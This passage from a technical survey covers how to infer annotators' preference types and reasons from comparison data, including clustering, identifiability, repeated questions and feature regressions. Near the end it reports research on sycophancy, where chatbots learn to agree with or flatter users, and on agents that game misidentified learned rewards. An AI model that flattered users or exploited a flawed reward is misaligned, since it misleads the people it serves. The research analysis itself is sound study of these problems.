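EM-DPO's assignments are soft, because each person can belong partly to several types. Chakraborty and colleagues used hard assignment, which places each person entirely in the type under which their choices are most probable, and trained each reward model only on the choices of the people assigned to its type. Their rule doesn't account for the types' shares, so the person in the example would go to type 1 even if it made up 10% of annotators, whereas EM-DPO would then give type 2 the higher probability. With many choices per person, the two methods should rarely differ, because one type's product becomes much larger than the others. When Chakraborty and colleagues tested their method on two simulated groups of equal size, every user was in the right cluster after the fourth round.

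Chidambaram and colleagues say that EM has better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering. Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds considerable complexity and lacks guarantees in this setting. Chidambaram and colleagues also acknowledge that EM is sensitive to where it starts, so the result of any single run is open to doubt.

Other methods summarise each annotator in a few numbers, then cluster the annotators by those numbers. The k-means baseline in the table averages the embeddings of all the responses a person chose. This average depends on the prompts the person saw as well as their taste. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) warns that learning each person's preferences separately is unstable when data are scarce. Its method pools the data within each cluster and refines the clusters and their reward models together. The paper tests this with 30 users and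 50 judgements from each.

### Clusters of real annotators

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) clustered 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not and 390 who had labelled Spanish ones. These people judged single texts rather than pairs, but the clustering problem is the same. The researchers described each person by how often they labelled tweets sexist, how often they agreed with the majority of the six people who saw the same tweet, and how evenly their answers were split. K-means found three English clusters, whose members labelled an average of 22%, 44% and 64% of their tweets sexist.

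These measurements don't show why a person said yes. Members of the 64% cluster may have a broad definition of sexism, or they may miss irony. Some may have received more sexist tweets, since each group of six labelled a separate set of about 57.

A model trained to represent a cluster can also exaggerate it. The researchers trained one language model per cluster to give that cluster's answer on tweets where the clusters disagreed. The model for the 22% cluster answered yes for only 1.5% of tweets, and the model for the 64% cluster did so for 95.3%, so studying these models would have given an exaggerated picture of how the annotators thought. Adding examples on which the clusters agreed corrected most of the exaggeration.

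Clusters sometimes follow demographic lines, but in the English tweet data there was no statistically significant link between cluster and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns, using a different method. A language model wrote a short description of each person's values from their ratings. The researchers then searched 100 of these descriptions for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned to their best-fitting description.

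On OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, one cluster was almost entirely self-described conservatives and another was mostly self-described liberals, although the method had no demographic information. On DICES, where 160 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations, the clusters cut across all the recorded demographic groups. Two clusters still kept 60% of the predictive information in the raters' past answers on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA.

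The contrast is unsurprising, since one dataset is about politics and annotators in the other differ mostly in how much offensive language they tolerate. We can't tell from a cluster's demographics why its members answer as they do. Two conservatives can oppose the same tax for unrelated reasons, and tolerance for swearing could be a real reason even if it is equally common in every age group.

### Choosing the number of types

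Developers usually choose K, the number of types, by trying several values. Chidambaram and colleagues compared values on held-out data and chose four for both datasets because score gaps either peaked at four or grew little beyond it, while accuracy showed no trend. The MPI dataset had only three personalities, so the K that does best on held-out data may differ from the number of types that produced the choices.

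A common alternative is the silhouette score, which compares each person's distance from members of their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 for well-separated clusters and close to 0 for people on the border between two. Mohammadi and colleagues used it to choose three clusters for English. For Spanish, two clusters scored higher than three (0.465 against 0.349), but they still used three because the two-cluster solution grouped together people whose yes rates ranged from 7% to 89%. This made sense for training a model for each labelling tendency, but the data alone were not enough to show that Spanish annotators fall into three types.

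Some models infer the number of clusters along with their other parameters. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) applied one to film preferences from MovieLens and found two clusters, where a standard mixture had left the number unclear. The nonparametric model and a standard mixture with two clusters predicted held-out comparisons almost equally well.

The economist Annie Liang treats the choice of K as a trade-off between types and mistakes. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, minimises

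K + λ × (number of choices that no type explains)

where λ sets how serious an unexplained choice is. One application uses milk purchases by 500 Danish households. A single preference ordering leaves 179 purchases unexplained. A second accounts for 100 of them, a third for about 53, a fourth for about 18 and a fifth for the last 8. An earlier analysis had concluded that five types were needed to explain everything. With λ = 0.04, a new type must explain at least 25 purchases to be worth adding, so Liang's method stops at three and treats the remaining 26 purchases as errors. The method relies on genuine preferences leaving a consistent pattern, while mistakes are scattered.

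### Clusters that reappear

Even with K fixed, a different sample of annotators might produce different clusters. To check, researchers draw many new samples from the data at random, cluster each one and compare the new clusters with the originals. One measure is the Jaccard index, the number of people in both versions of a cluster divided by the number in at least one. If a cluster of 50 keeps 45 members and gains 5, the index is 45/55, or 82%. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), which clustered product reviews, drew 200 such samples and treated clusters with an average index of 75% or more as stable. Its three clusters scored 77%, 91% and 76%.

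The adjusted Rand index compares two whole groupings. It is near 1 when they agree and near 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) applied it to records of students' online study. Resampling reproduced the five clusters almost perfectly, but they reflected how much students engaged with the material, not how well they had learned it. Stable clusters of annotators could similarly reflect working speed or the prompts people received, which resampling would reproduce as reliably as a shared political conviction.

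### People whom types misdescribe

Ruth and Omar both chose the short, favourable answer on rent control. An E-step based on that comparison alone gives them identical cluster probabilities, whatever K is. The model can separate them only if the data also contain comparisons like their second one, where the short answer is the more critical one. If short answers in a dataset are nearly always less critical, Ruth and Omar can stay in the same cluster indefinitely.

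A written description of the cluster would hide the problem. The members of one of Sorensen and colleagues' PRISM clusters are described as appreciating simplicity, and Omar could get the same label for choosing the short answer. The researchers warn that several values may fit the same ratings and that the language model may pick one arbitrarily.

People can also change type with the topic. Suppose type 1 prefers shorter answers and type 2 prefers answers that support rent control. Omar makes 15 comparisons about programming, where he always picks the shorter answer, and 5 about housing, where he always picks the longer answer because it favours rent control. Type 1's model gives each programming choice a probability of 0.8 and each housing choice 0.2, while type 2's gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the two types have equal shares, the E-step puts Omar in type 1 with probability 0.53. That looks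 like uncertainty about his type, but he always follows type 1 on programming and type 2 on housing.

Such people may be common. Liang cites Einav and others, who studied decisions in six areas of personal finance and found that a single attitude to risk could explain the choices of only about 30% of people.

Shen and colleagues' method, MiCRo, handles this by letting the types' shares depend on the prompt, so one scoring can dominate on housing questions and another on programming questions. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) also uses weights that vary with the input. But MiCRo's first stage doesn't link comparisons made by the same person, so its types are ways of choosing rather than groups of people. If a different scoring dominates on housing, the model doesn't show whether the same annotators switched or different ones answered those prompts.

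Careless annotators can form a type of their own. In the example with responses A, B and C, half the annotators scored all three equally. They could have read carefully and had no preference, or clicked without reading, and the mixture formula is the same in both cases. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the field lacks tools to tell how far a given annotation reflects a real preference. In the English tweet data, the lowest agreement rate was 43.5%, which could come from someone answering at random or someone with a firm minority view.

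Asking the same person the same question again helps separate these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that repeated questions reveal how much of the disagreement is persistent, and that an option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference to report. The repeat should swap the positions of the two responses. Otherwise someone who always picks the left response will seem to have strong and stable views.

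### From a cluster to a shared reason

Annotators in a cluster make similar choices on the comparisons in the dataset. To show that they also share a reason, a researcher has to change one feature at a time and see whether they respond the same way.

The researcher has to examine the results person by person. In a cluster of 50 people like Ruth and 50 like Omar, padding the favourable answer until it is the longer one would make the 50 Ruths switch but not the 50 Omars. The average would suggest that the cluster's members care moderately about length, which is true of none of them. Several such tests per person would let the researcher split the cluster in two and then ask each half about its choices. To call the half that didn't switch supporters of rent control, the researcher would also need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as their answers to a survey on housing policy.

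## What comparisons can and cannot identify

More comparisons make clusters and latent vectors more precise, but some questions about annotators' reasons would stay open however many comparisons a developer collected. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, set statistical and computational difficulties aside and assume that the researcher already knows the exact share of people who would choose each option in every pair. The unknown quantities are identifiable if only one set of values produces those shares. If several sets do, no algorithm can find the right one from the shares.

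More votes can reduce sampling error, but they can't always make scores identifiable. If seven people out of ten choose answer A, the true share could easily be 50% or 85%, and a thousand more votes would distinguish between the two. But annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so their votes never connect an answer about rent control with an answer about programming. Adding 5 to the score of every rent-control answer would leave every predicted choice unchanged, so more votes of the same kind would not show how the two topics' scores compare. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore defines identifiability relative to the comparison graph, which records the pairs of items that people compared.

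### Opposite types that cancel out

Suppose an annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and that half the annotators have weights β while the other half have exactly the opposite weights, −β. For any pair of responses, let d be the score gap for the first half, so that the gap for the second half is −d. The logistic function σ has the property that σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), so the share of people who choose A is

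½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½σ(d) + ½(1 − σ(d)) = ½

If annotators judge responses only by length, and half give brevity a weight of β while the other half give it −β, every pair splits 50/50 whatever β is. The data therefore look the same whether the two halves have strong opposing preferences, slight ones, or none. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that the distribution of weights in a population is not identifiable when each person makes one choice between two responses. The same applies when people make many choices but the developer pools them without recording which choices came from the same person.

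The proof shows only that identification can fail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that anonymous win rates do identify a mixture of exactly two Bradley–Terry types over at least five items, except in special cases that have zero volume in the space of possible scores and shares. Two equally common and exactly opposite types are one such case. Counting unknowns suggests why five items are enough. With n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates and 2n − 1 unknowns (n − 1 free scores for each type, plus one for the types' shares). Four items give 6 win rates and 7 unknowns, while five give 10 win rates and 9 unknowns.

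The two results don't conflict, because Chidambaram and colleagues allow any distribution of weights, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assume two types. A developer rarely knows that there are exactly two. Their theorem also requires accurate win rates for the same five answers to the same prompt, whereas MultiPref has only four judgements of each pair. A population close to a special case, such as one with opposite types in shares of 51% and 49%, would be identifiable in principle, but identifying it would take a very large number of votes.

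### A third option

A simple remedy is to let each person choose from three responses. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have brevity values of 1, 0 and −1 and are otherwise alike.

| Weights on brevity | Short against medium | Short against long | Medium chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 50% | 50% | 12% |

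People with a strong taste in either direction choose an answer at one end, so the medium answer loses votes as tastes get stronger. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from Fox and others, who proved in 2012 that one choice per person among at least three options identifies the whole distribution of weights. The result holds only if the scores are weighted sums of features that the researcher knows, the features vary freely in every direction, extreme weights are rare enough, and people's weights are independent of the options they see.

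These conditions don't guarantee a good estimate from a finite dataset. In the simulated test with opposite personalities, EM-DPO with a third option was still far less accurate for the opposed groups than models that were given each person's type.

### Linking choices to people

Annotator IDs also make it possible to distinguish opposing preferences from indifference. Suppose each person makes two comparisons in which the answers differ by 1 in brevity. If half the annotators have a weight of 2 on brevity and half have −2, about 79% of them will choose the shorter answer both times or the longer answer both times, compared with 50% if nobody cares about brevity.

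With enough choices, the developer can work out one person's weights without knowing anything about the population. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B) equal the weighted sum of their feature differences. Each comparison gives one linear equation in the person's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the equations have a single solution if the feature differences have full rank, meaning that there are as many linearly independent differences as features. They add that this condition is demanding for realistic reward models, which have very many features. Embeddings often contain thousands of numbers, far more than the number of comparisons a typical annotator makes.

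Assuming that people fall into types makes the task easier, because comparisons from people of the same type can be pooled. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studies users who each make only a few comparisons, under a mixture of Bradley–Terry types. For each user and item, its algorithm subtracts the number of times the user rejected the item from the number of times they picked it, then clusters users by these differences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons it needs per type grows with the number of types multiplied by the number of users or items, whichever is larger. The drawback is that users who fit none of the types are still assigned one.

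### Strength of preference

Anonymous votes also don't show how strongly each side feels. If everybody scores A about 0.4 above B, A wins 60% of the votes. A also wins 60% if 80% of people score A 1.1 higher, and so choose it three times in four, while the other 20% score B 10 points higher and almost always choose it. In the second case, though, the average score favours B by about 1.1.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that if there are at least two types of annotator and two responses, no method can reliably learn from anonymous data which response has the higher average score. So a better reward model would not have helped the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant.

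The same paper shows that linking two choices by the same person recovers part of the missing information. In the first population, the chance that a person would choose A on two independent occasions is 36%, which is 60% squared. In the second it is 45%. The excess over the square shows that people differ, and dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average gap gives an approximate variance for the score gaps. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because the method trains a model on any two comparisons by the same person and uses it to predict both choices when a comparison is repeated. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the model predicts repeated comparisons, which may never occur in the data.

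A developer who cannot link each annotator's choices could record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) recovers the population's average preference from anonymous choices and response times. It assumes a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. The speed at which the 20% choose B would reveal how heavily they favour it. Standard preference datasets don't include response times, though the paper argues that recording them would take little effort.

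One version of distributional preference learning gives each response its own spread of scores, but the predicted choice between two responses depends on their spreads only through the sum of the squares. Standard deviations of 3 for response A and 4 for response B therefore predict the same choice as 4 for A and 3 for B, so one comparison cannot show which response is more contested. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) calls this a fundamental identifiability problem and resolves it by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold.

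### Tastes that go together

An auditor might also want to know whether the people who like short answers are the ones who like uncritical answers. That depends on how people's scores for different responses are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that pairwise choices cannot identify these correlations in a standard model, where people's scores for a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution. For any averages and correlations of the scores for three or more responses, infinitely many other combinations produce the same pairwise win rates.

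In the simplest case, all responses have the same average score, and every pair splits 50/50 however the scores are correlated. Suppose A and B are nearly identical short answers and C is a long one. If people's scores for A and B rise and fall together, about half the population likes C best, and the rest are split between A and B. If the three scores vary independently, each answer is the favourite of a third. Pairwise comparisons give the same results in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking people to choose among all three answers.

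Pairwise choices and choices of the best among three are together sufficient for identification. Suppose B beats C for 50% of people and B is the best of all three for 25%. The other 25% who prefer B to C must rank A first, B second and C third. The same subtraction gives the probability of every other order. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine the averages and correlations, apart from a common shift and scale that affect no choice.

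Their algorithm needs a number of three-way rankings that grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and they prove that no method can do much better. That is feasible for the dishes on a menu, but a chatbot can give endless answers, so a developer would have to describe them by a few features and study how tastes for those features correlate. If the developer has annotator IDs, pairwise choices can also reveal correlations, because the developer can see how someone who picked A over C chose between B and C. However, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that a method of this kind needs many observations per person.

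### What a 50/50 split means

So far, annotators have had preferences and the difficulty has been to find out whose. Saravanan and colleagues ask whether there are lasting preferences behind the votes at all. They assume that each annotator has a stable tendency on a given comparison, from 1 for always preferring A to −1 for always preferring B, and may also have no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population:

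- μ is the average tendency, so A's share of forced votes is (1 + μ)/2.
- τ is the variance of the tendency between annotators, which they call persistent disagreement.
- α is the average probability of having no strict preference, whether because the answers seem equal or because the annotator would rather not choose.

When the interface demands a choice, annotators without a preference are assumed to flip a fair coin. Anonymous forced votes identify μ and nothing else. Three very different populations can produce a 50/50 split:

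| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random each time | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a strict preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If A gets 70% of the votes, every annotator might choose it 70% of the time (τ = 0), or 70% of annotators might always choose it while the rest never do (τ = 0.84).

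Repeated questions identify τ. Two votes by different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while two votes by the same person disagree with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

disagreement between people − disagreement of people with themselves = τ/2

In the 70/30 example, two people disagree 42% of the time. If they never change their own answers, τ is twice 0.42, or 0.84. If they also change their own answers 42% of the time, τ is 0. Repeats can't separate the first population in the table from the third, but an option to abstain can, because it reveals α directly.

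Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three kinds of comparison, each calling for a different response: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking the annotator for more information. Because all three had the same vote shares, a rule based on those shares distinguished them with near-chance accuracy. Adding only repeats or only abstentions still left two kinds indistinguishable, but adding both separated all three. The simulations used 512 ordinary votes per comparison, far more than real datasets collect. A developer who only wants to know how much of a dataset's disagreement persists could use far fewer, because the identity also holds for averages over many comparisons.

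The identity assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their tendency. Someone who remembers the first answer and wants to seem consistent will repeat it, which inflates τ. The fair coin assumption is also generous. If people without a preference tend to pick the longer response, forced votes will appear to show a preference for length that nobody has.

Real annotators often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They made the same choice in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had originally called one response slightly better, and in 74% of the other 46. The researchers excluded the slight preferences from their tests of models. The sample is small, and some participants may have switched from a preference to a tie, since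 they could also answer "about the same". But if two different people had disagreed on 45% of these comparisons and the same person on 32%, τ would be only 0.26, and most of the disagreement between people would be the same kind of inconsistency that each person shows when repeating a comparison.

### Where real disagreement comes from

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five annotators rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers called preferences divergent if annotators favoured different responses, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and listed the causes of disagreement,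 allowing for more than one cause per pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

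Some of these disagreements have little to do with preferences. When a prompt said "pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust database and the other showed a command prompt. Two annotators could want the same thing from a chatbot and still choose differently because they read the request differently.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and not from annotators' mistakes. The votes alone could not establish that, because each pair had votes from different people rather than repeated votes from the same person. By Saravanan and colleagues' theorem, such votes cannot distinguish lasting taste from passing whim. The researchers based their conclusion on their own reading of the responses, without asking the annotators. When they coded a further 50 pairs from each dataset, their codings agreed only moderately (a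 Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many pairs differ in length and also divide people, which is good evidence that length matters to someone but doesn't show that any particular annotator chose because of it.

Repeats would not settle that either. Saravanan and colleagues stress that τ covers any stable difference between annotators, including different readings of the instructions. A worker told to reward brevity and one told to reward completeness would disagree persistently even if they cared about the same things.

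### Reward, attention and default

An annotator who misses a difference leaves the same record as one who doesn't care about it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of choosing A over B as

log-odds = η + β × Δ

Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after careful thought. β, which is never negative, measures how much of that difference the annotator perceives with limited attention. (This β is unrelated to the weights β above.) η is a default, such as a habit of picking the left-hand answer or the more familiar format. The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people ration their effort to gather information before they choose.

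Suppose 73% of annotators choose A, so the log-odds are 1. Each of these accounts fits perfectly:

| Account | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat better and annotators notice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better but annotators barely notice | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B is better but habit favours A | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Annotators go entirely by habit | anything | 0 | 1 |

Xing proves that the same is true for any number of responses. Whatever rewards and attention levels a researcher proposes, some set of defaults makes them match the choices exactly. Without defaults, the majority choice in each pair indicates which response is better, but not how much better, because attention can still vary from pair to pair.

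A 50/50 split can mean either that two answers are about equally good or that one is much better in a way annotators don't see. Xing considers the second case more dangerous because it includes fluent answers with subtle errors.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, everyone would score A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0 on reflection, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the others. At one strength of attention, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. An ordinary reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, although the majority is correct in every comparison. The earlier population that split 60/40 between two rankings had the same win rates, except that B beat C 100% of the time, and the model ranked B first there too. An analyst could therefore mistake one group of annotators that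 finds some comparisons harder than others for two groups with different values.

Xing also tested whether real votes fit a single score, using 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C should add up to those of A over C. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes violated this rule, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated data where only chance could cause violations (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and it loses statistical significance when ties count as half a win for each side. It also isn't specific evidence about attention, because pooling people with different tastes has the same effect.

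Evidence about attention has to come from outside the choices. Xing reanalysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The size of the difference between the bars was known, and people's sensitivity to it varied sixfold. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times were informative, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times would probably not expose a hidden error in a chatbot's answer, though. Anyone who looks can see a bar's angle, but an annotator who never suspects the error may take as long to decide as if it weren't there. A more direct test would be to point the error out to some annotators and see whether their choices change.

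Some defaults, such as a habit of choosing the response on the left, are easier to isolate. If A's log-odds of being chosen are 1.5 when it appears on the left and 0.5 when it appears on the right, and position has the same effect both times, then the habit adds 0.5 on the left and the responses account for 1. A developer can't isolate a habit of picking concise answers this way, because making an answer longer changes the answer. Xing lists a systematic preference for concise answers among the possible defaults, but Ruth was reading on her phone, and brevity was her reason for choosing. Whether a tendency counts as a reward or a default depends on what the researcher thinks the annotator would endorse on reflection.

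### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that, in general, a person's actions alone don't identify what the person wants. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of the reward.

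Suppose Ruth always picks the shorter answer. She might like short answers and choose what she likes, like long answers and reliably choose the opposite of what she likes, or have no preferences and pick short answers mechanically. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her in new situations won't show which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't give us a reason to prefer the first account. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Any account of Ruth has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The mechanical account adds almost nothing to that description, while a realistic account of a person with particular wants and biases adds a good deal. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes one short extra instruction, so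 the perverse account is about as simple as the realistic one. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the choice of programming language, because one could design a language in which the realistic account is short.

People would assume that Ruth likes the answers she picks, because they assume that others mostly choose what they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model builds in the same assumption by making higher-scoring responses more likely to win. Armstrong and Mindermann treat such beliefs as normative assumptions rather than findings. They note that people must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

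Assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer rules out the perverse account, but it doesn't settle whether the owner of the smart pantry wants the crisps, or whether an annotator swayed by a response's opening words prefers that response. Asking the annotator provides new evidence, but the answer is also behaviour, and a researcher must assume something about the annotator's honesty and self-knowledge to interpret it.

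### Features that always differ together

Even if annotators notice everything and choose exactly as they prefer, a researcher may not be able to tell which feature deserves the credit. In Ruth and Omar's first comparison, the short answer was also the one more favourable to rent control. Suppose that this is true of every pair in a dataset, and that the two features always differ by the same amount, (1, 1). If a person chooses the short answer 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, and the equation for their weights is

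weight on brevity + weight on support for rent control = 2

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the comparisons equally well. Different choices of weights give different predictions only for a pair in which the short answer is more critical, where the feature difference is (1, −1).

| Weights (brevity, support) | Chooses short when it is favourable | Chooses short when it is critical |
|---|---|---|
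| (2, 0), Ruth | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2), Omar | 88% | 12% |
| (3, −1) | 88% | 98% |

The last row describes someone who likes brevity and mildly dislikes support for rent control, but would still choose the favourable answer as often as Omar does. A reward model has to settle on some weights, and a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights would select (1, 1) without any evidence from the annotators. Those weights describe someone who cares equally about brevity and support for rent control, which fits neither Ruth nor Omar.

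Comparisons of the second kind give a second equation, and the two equations together have a single solution. This is the simplest case of the full-rank condition. If such comparisons are rare, the weights are still identifiable, and the remaining problem is too little data. Suppose Ruth makes 1,000 comparisons, 990 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The standard error is then about 0.1 for the sum of her weights but about 1 for their difference, which determines which feature matters more to her.

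Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the mistake, because held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data and share the same pattern. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 pairwise preferences, with access to all the information the true reward depended on. The learned rewards predicted new preferences about as well as those in the training data. But agents trained to maximise the learned rewards did very badly by the true reward, even though they scored higher on the learned rewards than agents trained on the true one. The researchers found that other features were spuriously correlated with the true reward, and neither a large dataset nor access to the right features was enough to prevent the mistake.

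A list of features can also omit one that affected the annotators' choices. If short answers in a dataset tend to be more confident and nobody measured confidence, the weight on brevity will include some of the effect of confidence, even if the listed features vary independently of one another. Full rank guarantees a unique set of weights for the listed features, but those features may not have caused the choices.

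### What each kind of data identifies

The designs below can be combined, and several cost little to add to an ordinary annotation project. Each result holds only under the assumptions in the last column.

| Data design | What it identifies | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous choices between two responses | The share of people who choose each response | The sampled annotators represent the population |
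| The same, with at least five responses to one prompt | The scores and shares of two types, except in special cases | Exactly two types, each following the Bradley–Terry model |
| Annotator IDs, with many comparisons each | Each person's weights on listed features | Bradley–Terry choices, stable weights, and feature differences of full rank |
| The same comparison put to the same person again | How much disagreement persists (τ) | Stable tendencies, with the second answer independent of the first |
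| An option to abstain | How many people have no strict preference (α) and which way the rest lean (μ) | People abstain exactly when they have no strict preference |
| One choice among three responses per person | The distribution of weights in the population | Scores are weighted sums of known features that vary freely, extreme weights are rare, and weights are independent of the options shown |
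| Choices among three together with choices between two | Average scores and the correlations between them, up to a common shift and scale | Normally distributed scores |
| Anonymous choices with response times | The population's average preference | A drift-diffusion model of how people decide |
| Pairs in which features vary separately | Which of the listed features carries the weight | Bradley–Terry choices, and no unlisted feature that varies with the listed ones |

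## Response features that predict choices

Researchers need a list of features before they can estimate how much weight annotators give to brevity or to support for rent control. The oldest method is to write the list by hand. A researcher names features that might matter, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user, and records how the two responses in each pair differ on them. A logistic regression then estimates a weight for each feature. A large weight means that the feature helps to predict choices between responses that are similar on the other listed features.

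### Features named in advance

An early example is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which used 23 features to describe each pair of responses in the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. One of the most predictive features was whether a response matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This is consistent with a common explanation of sycophancy, that chatbots learn to agree with or flatter their users because annotators reward agreement.

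*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three datasets. A language model rated how much each response agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

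| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two responses most often agreed with the user to the same degree. When the user's facts are right, someone who just wants a correct answer will tend to choose the response that agrees, so part of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for accuracy. Accuracy can't explain the Arena votes on moral and interpersonal questions, where voters clearly favoured agreement even with invalid claims. Unlike the regression, these figures don't control for other features, so some of the gap may come from features that accompany agreement, such as warmth.

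Public leaderboards use the same technique to keep style from distorting their rankings. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, with one score per language model. It added four style features to the regression: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The log-odds of a win then become

log-odds = (score of model A − score of model B) + weights × style differences

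so the scores reflect how well each model does at equal length and with equal formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard and reports that users strongly prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. It also controls for loading time, which the usual record of a prompt and two responses doesn't contain.

A regression on named features finds only what it looks for, so a list without political features would credit Omar's choice to brevity.

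### Finding features without a list

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) describes WIMHF, a method that automatically finds response features that predict annotators' choices. It uses only the responses until the last step, which adds the annotators' choices.

The method first converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's represents how the two differ, but the individual numbers have no readable meaning. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes this difference using 32 features. Its encoder calculates a value for each feature and keeps only the largest values, about four per pair on average, setting the rest to zero. Its decoder reconstructs the difference from the remaining values. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which favours features that recur across many pairs.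 A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if B does.

Sparse autoencoders used to study the internals of language models often have tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues found that increasing the number of features in WIMHF made them more redundant and harder to interpret while barely improving predictions. They train a separate autoencoder for each dataset.

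Keeping most values at zero also reduces the rotation problem that makes latent coordinates hard to name. Suppose one pair of answers differs only in length, (1, 0), and another only in support for rent control, (0, 1). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, these differences become (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), so each pair needs two nonzero values instead of one. Training a sparse autoencoder therefore favors the original axes.

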